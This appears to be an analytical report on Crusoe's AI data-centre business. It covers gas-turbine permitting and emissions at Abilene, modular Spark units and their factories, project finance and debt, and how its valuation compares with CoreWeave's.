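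Permit filings in Armstrong County show more than 900 MW of gas turbines that could emit over 4.5 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to AllMind's *A New Google-Funded Data Center*, a summary of WIRED's reporting. Google told WIRED it had agreed to buy the wind power but had no contract for the gas. Crusoe and Tallgrass planned to power the Wyoming site, which Google has since bought, with gas turbines, fuel cells and grid power. Crusoe mentions capturing the carbon there as a long-term idea.

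The iron-air batteries come from the American start-up Form Energy. They store energy by turning rust back into iron and release it as the iron rusts again. ESS News' *Second-life EV batteries get tick from US data center operator* reports that the March 2026 deal was for 12 gigawatt-hours. Form designs its batteries to discharge over about 100 hours, so the order would provide roughly 120 MW, which would help during several days of weak wind but is small compared with the needs of a gigawatt campus. Crusoe also plans a 2027 nuclear demonstration at Idaho National Laboratory with the reactor start-up Aalo (Patel, 2026, *Aalo, Crusoe Plan 2027 INL Demonstration*). For the next few years, then, most new on-site power at Crusoe's campuses will come from gas.

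### Emissions and permits at Abilene

Crusoe's generators at oil wells burned gas that the operator would otherwise have flared, which was the basis of the company's early climate argument. That argument doesn't apply to Abilene, because the gas used there would not have been flared.

| | First gas plant | Second gas plant |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 360 MW | 1,330 MW |
| Greenhouse gases, upper limit per year | 1.6 million tons | nearly 6.8 million tons |
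| Other air pollutants, upper limit per year | about 1,000 tons | over 1,600 tons |
| Type of permit | minor | major |

The first plant's limits include emissions from 62 diesel generators. Actual emissions are usually lower than the permitted amounts, and they would be far lower if Crusoe used the turbines only for backup. If the first plant ran for 5% of the year, it would emit about 80,000 tons of greenhouse gases. The second plant's limit of 6.8 million tons appears to be based on full-time use. If the plant ran all year, that limit would equal about 0.58 tons per megawatt-hour, which is roughly what turbines of this kind emit. Companies often request higher limits than they need, but a plant meant only for emergencies would not require one this high.

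Turbines like these are quick to install partly because they are simple. They release their hot exhaust, while a large modern gas plant uses the heat from its exhaust to drive a second turbine and gets around 50% more electricity from the same fuel. Choosing turbines that are faster to install therefore raises both fuel costs and emissions per unit of electricity.

The most serious objection concerns how Crusoe got its permits. In 2024 Stargate's developers got minor permits for the ten turbines and 62 generators. Texas designed these permits for small polluters such as dry cleaners, and they require no environmental study, public notice or comment period. A year later the developers applied for a major permit to add 41 turbines and 18 generators. "All of this should have been rolled into one permit," Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency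 (EPA), told reporters. In its handbooks, the EPA calls a minor permit that precedes a major one a "sham permit".

It is unclear whether Crusoe planned the power plant expansion from the start. It had announced plans for 1.2 GW at Abilene in July 2024, so it expected the campus to grow, but it may have been counting on the grid for the additional power. James Doty, who worked at the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) for nearly 30 years, doubts that the expansion was a late decision. Either way, the first plant was already standing by the time neighbors and other members of the public could comment.

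Omaira Garcia, whose ranch house is about 500 yards from the turbines, said nobody told her about the campus until well after construction began. She first heard about the 41 additional turbines from reporters. Her 81-year-old neighbor, Paul Daniel, believes his home has lost much of its value. Crusoe replied that it takes quality-of-life concerns seriously and that its investments are paying for fire trucks, school expansions and road improvements in Abilene. That reply doesn't address the complaint about notice, and Garcia said the company had still not contacted her by July 2026.

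On-site power is fast to build in Texas partly because some permits have light requirements. Inside Climate News' *Developer Calls GW Ranch in Pecos County, Texas, the Largest Power Project* reports that many gas projects for data centers, with capacities of up to 500 MW, received these permits within a month. Crusoe's first plant was well under 500 MW. Texas regulators helped Crusoe build quickly at Abilene, and the company may not be able to repeat that speed in a stricter state.

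The major permit takes longer to get but requires tighter pollution controls. TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* lists two kinds of catalyst that will clean the exhaust. It also lists proposed annual emissions of 760 tons of nitrogen oxides, which can cause severe respiratory illness, 870 tons of carbon monoxide and 451 tons of particles. With the other main pollutants, the total is about 3,100 tons, nearly twice the figure Deceleration gave in December. Either the application changed during the review or Deceleration's figure covers fewer pollutants. By either figure, the second plant would pollute less per megawatt than the first.

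A separate application would allow the five GE Vernova turbines already at Abilene to burn diesel for up to 200 hours in any 12 months, according to TCEQ. Diesel would keep them running if the gas supply failed, as it did in much of Texas during the winter storm of February 2021.

The regulator, TCEQ, will hold a public meeting on the second plant on 21 December 2026, four weeks before Governor Greg Abbott leaves office on 19 January. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a longer pause on permits for data center projects. Abbott told TCEQ to stop issuing them in September, but approvals resumed in mid-November, after he lost his bid for re-election (Thomas 2026, *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*). TCEQ can decide quickly. It approved about 5 GW of on-site gas within days of resuming, as Thomas reported in a follow-up two days later.

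Even with a permit in January 2027, Crusoe would have a tight schedule. Microsoft's two buildings are due eight and ten months later, in September and November. The first plant took 13 months, and the second is almost four times as large. The buildings may still open on time, because Crusoe can install turbines in stages and use the grid in the meantime. But a long pause on permits could leave them short of power.

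### Factories in three states

Crusoe began manufacturing for its oil-field business, which needed hundreds of containers full of computers. In 2022 it bought Easter-Owens, a builder of modular data centers in Arvada, near Denver. Bisnow's *$200M Brighton Facility Will Make Modular Data Centers* reports that the purchase became the basis for making modular units and electrical systems. In 2024 Crusoe spent $10 million turning its repair shop in Tulsa, Oklahoma, into a factory, according to Segal and colleagues. It also manufactures in Louisiana. By March 2026 more than 500 people worked at its plants in the three states.

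The electrical products matter most to the large campuses. According to BriefGlance's *Crusoe's 5 GW Milestone*, these components otherwise take a long time to obtain, and Crusoe ships them to its sites in prefabricated sections. One example is switchgear, the cabinets of switches and circuit breakers that distribute power through a building and cut it off during a fault. A finished building with chips inside can't open until its switchgear arrives. By making its own, Crusoe can supply its most urgent project first instead of waiting behind a supplier's other customers.

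Crusoe still depends on outside suppliers for the two most expensive things on a site, since it buys its turbines from GE Vernova and Caterpillar and its GPUs mainly from Nvidia. In-house production also adds fixed costs, because if campus construction slowed, Crusoe would have to keep paying for factories and staff that a rival with outside suppliers could do without.

The newest factory is in Brighton, northeast of Denver. Crusoe (2026) announced it in March as a 352,000-square-foot plant for Spark units that would create more than 200 jobs. The company put the investment at more than $200 million, including the building and the first batch of units, and expected to complete the first units in the third quarter.

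### Inside a Spark unit

A Spark unit is a metal enclosure slightly larger than a shipping container. It holds racks of GPUs and equipment for power, cooling and fire suppression, and staff can monitor it remotely. Forbes puts its power at about 1 MW, less than a hundredth of that of one building at Abilene. Customers can use one unit or join several into a cluster.

The number of chips per unit depends on the chip model. Energy Connects' *Crusoe, Redwood Partner on Data Center Powered by Used Batteries* (2025) reports 2,000 GPUs at the first site, in Nevada, which would be 500 per unit if there were four units. A 1 MW unit could power six or seven of Nvidia's current 72-GPU racks, or about 430 to 500 chips.

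Those racks need liquid cooling, but the original Spark uses air. Crusoe planned to introduce a liquid-cooled version in the second half of 2026. The air-cooled Spark can house older chips and less densely packed versions of new ones, but not the machines that AI developers most want.

Crusoe says it can deliver a Spark unit in as little as three months. Dina reports that Crusoe also claims factory building cuts the work on site from years to weeks. Neither figure includes the wait for electricity, which factory building doesn't shorten. But Spark's advantage in speed comes as much from its small demand for power as from the factory, because a few megawatts are much easier to find than a gigawatt. A substation may have 5 MW to spare, while a campus the size of Abilene usually needs new power lines or its own plant.

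Crusoe's co-founder compares the units to Lego and argues that indoor work removes much of the unpredictability of a building site (Cavness, 2026, *Going big (and small) in AI infrastructure*). That is plausible, since rain doesn't stop factory work and workers get faster when they repeat the same job. Other companies have reached a similar view. Nvidia introduced its own design, the DSX Pod, in October 2026. LeMagIT's *DSX Pod* (2026) reports that it puts 72-GPU racks into containers that crews can install in under two weeks. Microsoft and Amazon also have modular data centers, according to *Nvidia DSX POD targets AI factories* (Chang, 2026). *Beyond Modular* (Vincent, 2026) names Siemens and Vertiv among the equipment makers moving work from construction sites into factories.

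Crusoe announced its support for Nvidia's DSX Pod design in the same week. A common standard like this would make Crusoe's Spark units easier to sell, but it would also let other manufacturers make something very similar. The property firm JLL expects worldwide sales of modular and very small data centers to grow from $11 billion in 2025 to $48 billion by 2030, which is enough to attract many competitors.

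### Solar panels and used car batteries in Nevada

Spark's first public test is in Sparks, Nevada, on the grounds of Redwood Materials, a battery recycler run by Tesla co-founder JB Straubel. A battery pack that has become too weak for a car can often still store power for years in a building, where weight and size hardly matter. Redwood connected hundreds of these packs to solar panels, and the system started running in June 2025. It can deliver 12 megawatts and store 63 megawatt-hours. Construction took just under four months, according to Redwood Materials' *Redwood and Crusoe expand compute to 7x scale*.

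In March 2026, Crusoe (2026) reported that the system had been available 99.2% of the time over seven months, which leaves about 40 hours without power from the panels and batteries. With the grid as a backup, Crusoe's cloud service reached 99.9%, or about five hours of interruption over the same period. Availability of 99.2% is good for a new kind of power supply, but a customer paying for GPUs by the hour would notice the difference between the two figures, which explains why Crusoe also uses the grid.

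The original site was very small. Latitude Media's *Crusoe and Redwood Materials are powering a data center* described it at launch as a 1 MW proof of concept with two Spark units, Nvidia A100 and B200 chips and 20 acres of solar panels. Crusoe later counted four units, so it may have added two after the launch. Twenty acres of panels produce 3 to 4 MW in full sun and average about 1 MW over day and night, so they were well matched to a 1 MW data center.

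Crusoe plans to add 20 units, for a total of 24, and describes the larger site as a 20 MW project on the same energy system. The batteries can deliver only 12 MW at once, and they store 63 MWh, which is about three hours' use at 20 MW, compared with more than two days' at 1 MW. Unless Redwood adds much more solar capacity, most of the electricity will have to come from the grid. The used batteries would then mainly supply the site when the grid is short of power. That is still useful, because a utility may connect a customer sooner if the customer can stop drawing power at busy times.

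Some of the new units may not be in place yet, but part of the expansion had probably opened by June 2026. That month a Crusoe manager spoke of powering "thousands of Blackwell GPUs" with recycled batteries (Godwin, 2026, *Crusoe AI puts energy first to power sustainable AI infrastructure at scale*). Blackwell is the chip generation that includes the B200.

In CBS News' *How used EV batteries could help fuel the AI boom*, Cavness called gas a great solution for speed but said batteries could be just as quick while using a renewable source. The Nevada site supports this claim at a scale of about a megawatt. A site the size of Abilene would need more than 20,000 acres of solar panels at the same ratio of panels to load.

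### From 100 units a year to a gigawatt

Lochmiller told the Wall Street Journal in September 2026 that the Brighton factory could eventually make up to 1 GW of Spark capacity a year. At 1 MW per unit, that is about 1,000 units a year, or four every working day. Six months earlier, Crusoe had told Forbes that it hoped to make 100 units a year. The factory was due to finish its first unit in summer 2026.

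Crusoe has built many modular data centers in containers before. The Bitcoin business it sold in 2025 had more than 425 of them, but Crusoe built them over about six years, and they held cheaper machines that didn't need a fast network.

Filling the units with GPUs would be harder than making them. A gigawatt of Spark units a year would hold about 500,000 GPUs. At $40,000 each, the assumption used earlier for an H100 with its share of the server, the GPUs would cost $20 billion a year, about five times the Series F. Crusoe could raise that much only by borrowing against customers' contracts, or avoid the expense by selling units to companies that supply their own chips. The gigawatt is therefore best read as the factory's possible capacity, and 100 MW a year as the nearer goal. The Thinking Machines contract, mostly on Spark sites, is a start toward that goal.

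### Does inference need a site like Abilene?

Spark's market depends on Lochmiller being right that inference doesn't need a huge campus. Training a leading model can take hundreds of thousands of chips, and he called running inference at that scale "a bit of overkill". His reasoning is based on how much data the chips have to exchange.

In a common method of training, groups of GPUs process different data, and each group calculates how every parameter in the model should change. The groups must average their results before starting the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one set of changes is 2 terabytes. A link of 400 gigabits per second between two sites would take 40 seconds to carry it, and training repeats the exchange many thousands of times. Inside one building, thousands of such links work at once. Developers do train across several large sites by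 exchanging results less often, but spreading the work over hundreds of containers would leave the chips idle most of the time.

A request to a trained model is tiny by comparison. A 10,000-token document is about 40 kilobytes of text, which the same link carries in a millionth of a second, and the answer is even smaller. A company can therefore put a copy of the model at each site and send each request to whichever site has spare capacity.

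Even very large models can run in a small data center, which supports Lochmiller's argument. The whole model has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. The Crusoe manager in Godwin's article put the memory of 800 Blackwell GPUs at about a quarter of a petabyte, or some 300 gigabytes each. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fits on four such chips, plus a few more for work in progress. A model ten times larger would need fewer than 50, a tenth of one Spark unit. Large operators do save money by spreading a popular model over many more chips, with some processing requests and others generating answers, but a cluster of a few units can do that too.

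Cavness writes that small sites near users make AI respond faster. This is Crusoe's favorite argument for them, but for most inference it is a weaker reason to choose a small site than available power. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a thousandth of a second, so moving a data center 2,000 kilometers closer saves about a fiftieth of a second on the round trip. Nobody would notice that in a long chatbot answer, which takes several seconds to write. Voice assistants and robots benefit more, and some governments and hospitals want their data to stay in a particular place regardless of speed.

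Cost is the more serious problem, because every site needs land, a power connection, security and a fiber link, whether it has one unit or a hundred. Repairs are also harder at remote sites. If one GPU in 20 fails each year, a 500-chip site has a failure about every two weeks. Abilene has a technician and spare parts on site, while a remote unit has to wait for a visit or run with failed chips. Small sites also need more spare capacity if each serves only its own area, since demand varies more in one town than across a country. Sending overflow to other sites solves most of that problem if the network links are good.

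Higher building costs may matter less than they seem to, because most of the money goes into the chips. Crusoe has not published a price for Spark, but Abilene's buildings cost about $12.5 million per megawatt. If a one-megawatt Spark site cost 20% more, the difference would be $2.5 million. The site's 500 chips would cost about $20 million. If they started work six months sooner instead of sitting in storage, and Crusoe sold 75% of their hours at $2.82 each, they would earn about $3.4 million after running costs, which is more than the extra building cost. They would not earn enough to cover that cost if they started only three months sooner, or if rental prices fell sharply.

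Small sites also limit how much computing a single failure can stop. The cooling failure at Abilene stopped whole buildings, whereas a similar failure in a Spark unit would stop about 500 chips, and requests could go elsewhere. But a large campus can switch between training and inference from month to month, depending on which pays better. Scattered containers are only well suited to inference, so Crusoe would have less choice if demand for inference were weaker than expected.

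The large cloud companies can also run inference on their existing campuses, where older chips become available as training moves to newer chips. Spark has to compete with that capacity on price, and it is best able to do so while power remains hard to get. If utilities connect big sites within a year or two, the higher cost of small sites will be harder to justify.

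## How does Crusoe pay for projects that cost more than the round raised?

Lenders, co-owners and customers pay for most of what Crusoe builds. The $3.9 billion Series F comes to about $650 million per gigawatt of Crusoe's contracted capacity, which is just over 6 GW, but the buildings for a gigawatt cost at least $8 billion. Crusoe uses its own money for work that is too early or too risky for a lender, and for its share of each project it co-owns.

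### The cost of a gigawatt

*Financing the Data Center Boom*, a memo by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, estimates that an AI data center built in 2026 costs between $21 million and $31 million for each megawatt once the GPUs and servers are in it. The empty shell accounts for between $8 million and $14 million of that. The shell figure must include electrical and cooling equipment, because walls and a roof cost far less. At these rates, a gigawatt of buildings costs $8 billion to $14 billion, and the computers add another $13 billion to $17 billion. These figures may not include an on-site gas plant.

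Abilene's costs fit these ranges. Its buildings cost about $12.5 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that each building costs $3.9 billion with its chips, which works out to $26 billion per gigawatt.

At Cleary Gottlieb's prices, buildings for 6 GW would cost $48 billion to $84 billion, or 12 to 22 times the Series F. Filling them with computers would bring the total to between $126 billion and $186 billion. Crusoe doesn't have to find all of that, because different companies pay for different parts:

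| Project | Who pays for the buildings | Who pays for the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, first eight buildings | Crusoe, its co-owners and their lenders | Oracle |
| Abilene, two buildings for Microsoft | probably Crusoe, partners and lenders | probably Microsoft |
| Google's campus in Armstrong County | probably Google | Google |
| Crusoe Cloud | Crusoe, or a landlord that rents it space | Crusoe and its lenders |

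A megawatt of Crusoe Cloud takes more than twice as much capital as a megawatt leased to Oracle. If the cloud business grows faster than the campuses, the Series F will fund fewer megawatts.

### How project finance works

Developers pay for most large data centers with project finance, in which a company set up for one project borrows money and repays it from that project's income. A typical deal has five steps:

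1. The developer sets up a separate company that owns one site and nothing else.
2. A tenant signs a long lease with that company.
3. The developer and its partners put in part of the cost as equity.
4. Lenders advance the rest in stages as the builders finish each piece of work. Their security is the building and the rent.
5. After the building opens, the rent covers running costs first, then the loan payments. The owners keep whatever is left.

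Lenders depend mainly on the tenant's rent for repayment. A bank that would never lend a start-up $10 billion may lend that much against 15 years of rent from Oracle. But no rent comes in until the building opens, so the bank also needs to believe that the developer can finish it.

Suppose a building costs $1 billion, enough for about 80 MW at Abilene's price. The owners put in $300 million, and lenders supply the other $700 million at 7% interest, repaid in equal yearly payments over a 15-year lease. After running costs, the tenant's rent leaves $120 million a year.

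The loan payments take $77 million of that each year and leave $43 million for the owners, about 14% of what they put in. Over the whole lease, the owners earn 11.6% a year, even if the building is worth nothing at the end. They would have earned about 8.4% if they had paid the full $1 billion themselves. The lenders are fairly safe, since the rent could fall by more than a third and still cover the loan payments.

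If the building opens a year late, after the lenders have advanced the whole loan, the owners have to pay that year's $49 million of interest with no rent coming in.

| | On time | One year late |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' total investment | $300 million | $349 million |
| Years before rent begins to arrive | none | one |
| Left for the owners each year after that | $43 million | $43 million |
| Owners' yearly return over the lease | 11.6% | 7.9% |

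The delay reduces the owners' return by about a third, but the lenders lose nothing unless the owners run out of money. Some leases also let a tenant claim compensation or leave if a building is very late. The owners also bear cost overruns, because lenders normally commit a fixed sum. If construction went 10% over budget, the owners would have to find another $100 million, a third more than they had planned to invest.

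### Who paid for Abilene

The site's first two buildings received $3.4 billion of funding in October 2024. In May 2025 the owners secured another $11.6 billion in debt and equity commitments for the other six, bringing the total to $15 billion, the figure Crusoe (2025) gave in June. Bisnow puts the first two buildings at $4 billion, but $3.4 billion fits Crusoe's total better.

Most of the money came from JPMorgan. Sacra reports $9.6 billion of debt from the bank and $5 billion of equity from Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl. It also lists a $7.1 billion construction loan for the second phase, which must be part of the $9.6 billion, since otherwise the total would be well over $15 billion. Subtracting gives an approximate split for each phase:

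| | First two buildings | Next six buildings | Whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | $2.5 billion | $7.1 billion | $9.6 billion |
| Equity | $0.9 billion | $4.5 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Total | $3.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Share from lenders | 74% | 61% | 64% |

The equity works out to slightly more than Sacra's $5 billion, probably because of rounding. Banks usually sell parts of such a large loan to other lenders, so JPMorgan may have kept only some of the risk.

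Blue Owl's funds almost certainly supplied most of the equity, although the owners have not published their shares. Crusoe had raised only about $1.4 billion from its shareholders before the Series E in October 2025, and much of that had gone into its oil-field and cloud businesses, so it could hardly have paid half of $5 billion in cash. Crusoe may also have received part of its stake in return for finding and developing the site, as developers often do.

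This arrangement let Crusoe build a $15 billion campus when investors valued the company at $2.8 billion. In exchange, a large part of the future rent will go to Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, the smaller co-owner.

The delays at Abilene were probably expensive. If the owners had drawn the full $7.1 billion at an assumed 7% interest rate, each three months without rent would have cost them about $124 million in interest. The actual cost was probably lower because some buildings opened before others, but the loan's interest rate isn't known.

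If OpenAI stopped paying for its computers, Oracle would still owe the rent. If Oracle also failed to pay, the owners would lose their income, and JPMorgan and the other lenders could take over the buildings. The owners would lose their investment before the lenders lost anything.

### Brookfield's loan against unfinished projects

In June 2025 an affiliate of Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, agreed to lend Crusoe up to $750 million through a credit facility, which lets Crusoe borrow money as it needs it. Crusoe planned to spend the money on data centers and its cloud service.

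The collateral is unusual. Norton Rose Fulbright (2025), the law firm that represented Crusoe, describes a "borrowing base" that depends on the changing value of at least eight pending construction projects for hyperscalers. These projects were probably individual buildings rather than whole campuses, because a year later Crusoe counted only five contracted campuses.

With a borrowing base, the lender periodically values the collateral and lends only a fraction of that value. Suppose the projects are worth $1.25 billion and Brookfield lends 60% of that, which is $750 million. If one customer pulls out and the value falls to $1 billion, the limit drops to $600 million. If Crusoe has already borrowed the full $750 million, it has to repay $150 million or offer additional collateral.

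If a tenant failed to pay, or never signed, Crusoe would lose money first. Brookfield would lose money only if Crusoe couldn't repay it and the projects sold for less than the debt. Brookfield's collateral might be hard to sell in that case. If a building has its own construction loan, the construction lenders normally have first claim on the building, and Brookfield could claim only what was left for Crusoe.

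The facility may also have helped Crusoe pay for its part of projects like Abilene. If so, Crusoe would have borrowed some of the money it invested as equity, which would increase its gains if rents arrived on time and its losses if they didn't.

### Neuberger's loan for power equipment

On 22 October 2026 Crusoe announced a $700 million facility from Neuberger Specialty Finance, part of the New York investment firm Neuberger, to pay for power infrastructure at its data centers. Crusoe was still borrowing five weeks after raising billions of dollars from shareholders in the Series F.

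Neuberger's specialty team lends against particular assets. The firm's host says in *How Asset-Based Finance Is Powering the AI Infrastructure Boom* that the lender aims to earn a good return on tangible collateral without betting on which technology will win. The turbines, engines and related equipment therefore probably secure the Crusoe facility, perhaps along with payments from the customers who use the power.

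Gas turbines should hold their value longer than GPUs, since they can run for decades. A lender could also sell them to a utility or another developer, and should find a buyer as long as new turbines are scarce. If a data center customer stopped paying, Crusoe would have to make the loan payments from other income. If it couldn't, Neuberger could take the turbines and would lose money only if they sold for less than Crusoe still owed.

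Crusoe had placed large orders for such equipment earlier in the year. In April PROENERGY (2026) announced a contract to supply 13 gas turbines of 50 MW each by summer 2027, for "upcoming hyperscale datacenter projects". In June Crusoe (2026) announced an order for 438 MW of gas engines from the Norwegian manufacturer Bergen Engines, plus a letter of intent for another 310 MW. The firm orders total 1,088 MW. At an illustrative price of $1 million per megawatt, Neuberger's $700 million would cover about two thirds of their cost.

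### The Jane Street contract as security

In late August 2026, Bloomberg reported that Crusoe was seeking a loan for chips, backed by its contracts with Jane Street. No report confirms that a lender signed, although The Next Web concluded from Bloomberg's report that the contract was already collateral.

These loans resemble project finance, with GPUs in place of a building. A separate company usually buys the chips, collects the customer's payments and uses them to repay the lenders. The lenders can also seize the chips, but chips lose value so quickly that the customer's contract is the more important security.

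If Jane Street stopped paying, Crusoe would have to rent the chips to someone else at the market price. Any shortfall would first come out of the money Crusoe had put into the chips. After that, the lenders would lose money unless Crusoe's parent company had guaranteed the loan.

The terms of the Crusoe loan aren't known, but two competitors borrowed in a similar way that summer:

| | CoreWeave | Nebius |
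|---|---|---|
| Amount | $2.6 billion | $775 million |
| Security | GPUs and customer contracts | installed GPUs and contracted payments |
| Length of the loan | about five years | until 2030 |

CoreWeave took out a five-year loan through a company created for the purpose, with JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG as arrangers. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's customer contracts last only about three years on average. If CoreWeave repaid the loan evenly, it would still owe about $1 billion when an average contract ended, and it would have to find new customers for three-year-old chips to repay the rest. Jane Street's contract with Crusoe lasts five years, so Crusoe could repay a five-year loan before the contract expired, which should make its lenders more comfortable than CoreWeave's.

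*Nebius raised $775 million by borrowing against its GPUs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nebius, a listed cloud company based in Amsterdam, pays interest at 2.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans. If SOFR were 4%, that would be 6.5%, or $65 million a year on each $1 billion borrowed. Crusoe could hope for a similar rate if lenders regarded Jane Street as a very safe customer.

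Lenders may have been less generous by September. Campbell reported that month in *Jane Street-Linked Data Center Debt Sours* that a different data center debt deal linked to Jane Street had fallen out of favor with investors. That debt appears to involve another developer, but the investors' reaction suggests that a rich customer isn't enough for some lenders, who also worry about whether the site will open on time and how much similar debt is already for sale.

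Crusoe may have other contracts to borrow against. The Next Web reports that it signed new computing deals with Meta earlier in 2026.

### What shareholders' money pays for

Project lenders want a site, permits and a signed tenant before they commit. Loans are poorly suited to the work before that point because a project that fails early has no income to repay them. Shareholders' money pays for that work and covers the losses from failed projects. Shareholders accept the risk because they share in the profit if the company succeeds.

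Turbine deposits are one such expense, because a turbine maker wants money when it accepts an order, often long before the machine exists and can serve as collateral. PROENERGY's announcement doesn't name a site for its 13 turbines, so Crusoe may have ordered some of them before it knew exactly where they would go. If the project they were meant for fell through, Crusoe would have to use them elsewhere or sell them.

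Crusoe also pays for early work on sites that have no customer. It may have recovered its spending in Wyoming when Google bought the site, but a developer with a pipeline of more than 40 GW will have other sites that nobody buys.

Crusoe also needs shareholders' money for its factories, at least until they have steady orders. The Spark factory alone costs $200 million, or about 5% of the Series F. A lender could take the building as security, but specialized production lines are hard to resell.

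The largest use of the Series F is likely to be Crusoe's share of the equity in its campuses. About 1.2 GW of its contracted capacity is the original Abilene campus, which is already funded, and Google will probably own another 1 GW. That leaves about 3.8 GW to fund. If all of that were leased campuses built at Abilene's price, with lenders again supplying 64%, the owners would need about $17 billion of equity. Crusoe could buy 23% of those campuses if it put in the whole Series F. Its share could rise to 41% if lenders supplied 80% of the cost, but then a smaller fall in rent would leave Crusoe's campuses unable to cover their loan payments.

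This rough calculation overstates the share Crusoe can afford, because some of the 3.8 GW belongs to Crusoe Cloud, which also needs chips, and Crusoe can't spend the whole round on equity. Unless the company raises much more money, its shareholders will probably receive a minority of the profit from many of the buildings in its 6 GW of contracts.

Crusoe can use the same equity for more than one project. Take the $1 billion building from the earlier example. After it opens, investors might value it at $1.5 billion, because it brings in $120 million a year and they are satisfied with an 8% return. The owners could then take out a new loan of $975 million and repay the original $700 million. They would still own the building and have $275 million, nearly all the money they first put in, for the next project.

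At 7% over 15 years, though, the new loan would raise payments from $77 million to $107 million a year, leaving only $13 million of rent to spare. Refinancing also depends on lenders being willing to lend when a building opens, and many other companies want the same money. According to Neuberger, large cloud companies and firms that rent out GPUs plan to spend more than $750 billion on AI and data centers in each of 2026 and 2027.

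### How much does Crusoe owe?

Crusoe has not published its total debt, but its known loans give a minimum for what it and its projects have arranged to borrow since late 2024:

| Lender | Purpose | Maximum amount |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Abilene's first eight buildings | $9.6 billion |
| Brookfield | data centers and cloud | $750 million |
| Neuberger | power equipment | $700 million |
| Upper90 and others | GPUs for Crusoe Cloud | $225 million |
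| Victory Park Capital | cloud capacity in Iceland | $175 million |
| Total | | about $11.5 billion |

Two of these loans are for the cloud business. Upper90 (2025), a private lender, led the group that made one of them, which included a Canadian public pension manager. The other, from Victory Park, paid for an expansion in a data center that Crusoe rents from the Nordic company atNorth, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents Victory Park Capital in Debt Financing* (2025).

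The total excludes any loan backed by Jane Street's contracts and any borrowing for Microsoft's buildings or the other newer campuses, which could be much larger. But Crusoe may not have borrowed up to the limits, and it may have repaid some of the money.

Published totals for Crusoe's funding can include some of this debt without listing it separately. Sacra puts the total raised by October 2025 at about $3.9 billion, while Deutscher put it at $2.77 billion in July 2026. Crusoe raised no new round between those dates. The difference is close to the combined $1.15 billion limit of the Brookfield, Upper90 and Victory Park facilities, so Sacra probably counted those loans as funding and Deutscher counted only shares. Sacra's total matches the size of the $3.9 billion Series F by coincidence.

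The joint venture owes the Abilene loans, so Crusoe's creditors and shareholders bear only part of them. If Crusoe owned a quarter of the venture, its share of the debt would be $2.4 billion. In most project finance, lenders can take the project but not the developer's other property, an arrangement known as non-recourse lending. If the Abilene loans work this way, the most Crusoe could lose there is its investment, its fees and its share of the rent.

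Lenders often make an exception during construction, because an unfinished data center earns nothing and is hard to sell. They may ask the developer to guarantee that it will finish the building or cover cost overruns. Crusoe was both builder and part owner at Abilene, so it was the natural company to give such a guarantee, though it isn't known whether it did. These guarantees usually end when the building is complete, so any risk to the parent from Abilene would have shrunk as buildings opened in 2026. New guarantees for Microsoft's buildings could have increased the parent's risk.

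The Brookfield facility probably gives its lender a more direct claim on the parent. Norton Rose Fulbright names Crusoe Inc. as its client in the deal, and the value of several projects sets the borrowing limit. A failure at one campus could therefore affect the rest of the company, even if that campus's own lenders had no claim outside it. Crusoe would lose its equity in the campus, and Brookfield could demand repayment at the same time.

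## Is the price reasonable beside those of similar companies?

Compared with CoreWeave, Crusoe looks expensive relative to its revenue but cheap relative to its signed contracts. The round valued Crusoe at 14 to 15 times the revenue it was projecting for 2026, about three times CoreWeave's multiple at a spring share price. But the price was only 22 cents per dollar of contracted value, about half of CoreWeave's figure. The two measures differ mainly because Crusoe has signed contracts for many campuses that it hasn't built. The price is reasonable only if Crusoe builds most of them roughly on time. Shares in AI companies fell sharply soon after the round, so a new investor in December would probably have asked for a lower price.

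### Revenue from leaks and estimates

Crusoe doesn't publish accounts, and the available revenue figures are leaked numbers, projections and outside estimates. Hemmadi (2025), in *Crusoe seeks US$1B at US$10B valuation for more data centres*, reports what unnamed people told The Information in August 2025. ION Analytics' *Crusoe monitored for 2026 IPO as company evaluates options* cites another unnamed source from December 2025. The longest projections are in *Crusoe Pre-IPO Shares*, a June 2026 guide for investors by Nichols. He co-founded an investing community that can offer its members shares in private companies, so he isn't neutral, but he is fairly critical of the price.

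| Year | Revenue | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $152 million | outside estimate |
| 2024 | $276 million | outside estimate |
| 2024 | $250 million | leak, August 2025 |
| 2025 | $998 million | company projection, early 2025 |
| 2025 | about $500 million | leaks, August and December 2025 |
| 2026 | $2.0 billion to $2.2 billion | company projections, from a leak and Nichols |
| 2027 | $3.6 billion | company projection |
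| 2028 | $5.5 billion | company projection |

The two figures for 2024 are close, so the true number is probably near them. More than half of that revenue came from Bitcoin mining, which Crusoe no longer owns. Sacra's *Crusoe at $276M revenue* attributes $152 million to mining and $124 million to the AI cloud. If nearly all of the $500 million in 2025 came from AI, AI revenue roughly quadrupled in a year, while total revenue rose only about 80%. Some of the 2025 revenue may still have come from Bitcoin, since the sale of the mining business to NYDIG was only announced that March.

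The $998 million that Asplund reported for 2025 was too high by about half. The Jane Street contract's average annual value is about five times Crusoe's 2025 revenue, based on the later figure.

CoreWeave's projections were also too high. Weinberg reports in *CoreWeave Faces Reality Check on Bullish Growth Forecasts* that the company told private investors in the fall of 2024 that revenue would quadruple to $8 billion in 2025. Its actual revenue was about $5.1 billion, 36% less. If Crusoe missed its 2026 projection by the same percentage, its revenue would be $1.3 billion to $1.4 billion, and the Series F valuation would be more than 20 times that.

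It isn't obvious where $2 billion would come from in 2026. Segal and colleagues expected Abilene to contribute $250 million. Crusoe Cloud would have to grow several times over to supply the rest, unless Crusoe also counts payments from Google for building its campus. Those payments could be large but would leave little profit.

No reliable figure for Crusoe's profit or loss has come out. One of ION Analytics' sources said Crusoe's projections supported the view that it could come to generate significant cash. But given how much Crusoe was building and borrowing in 2026, it was almost certainly spending far more cash than it took in.

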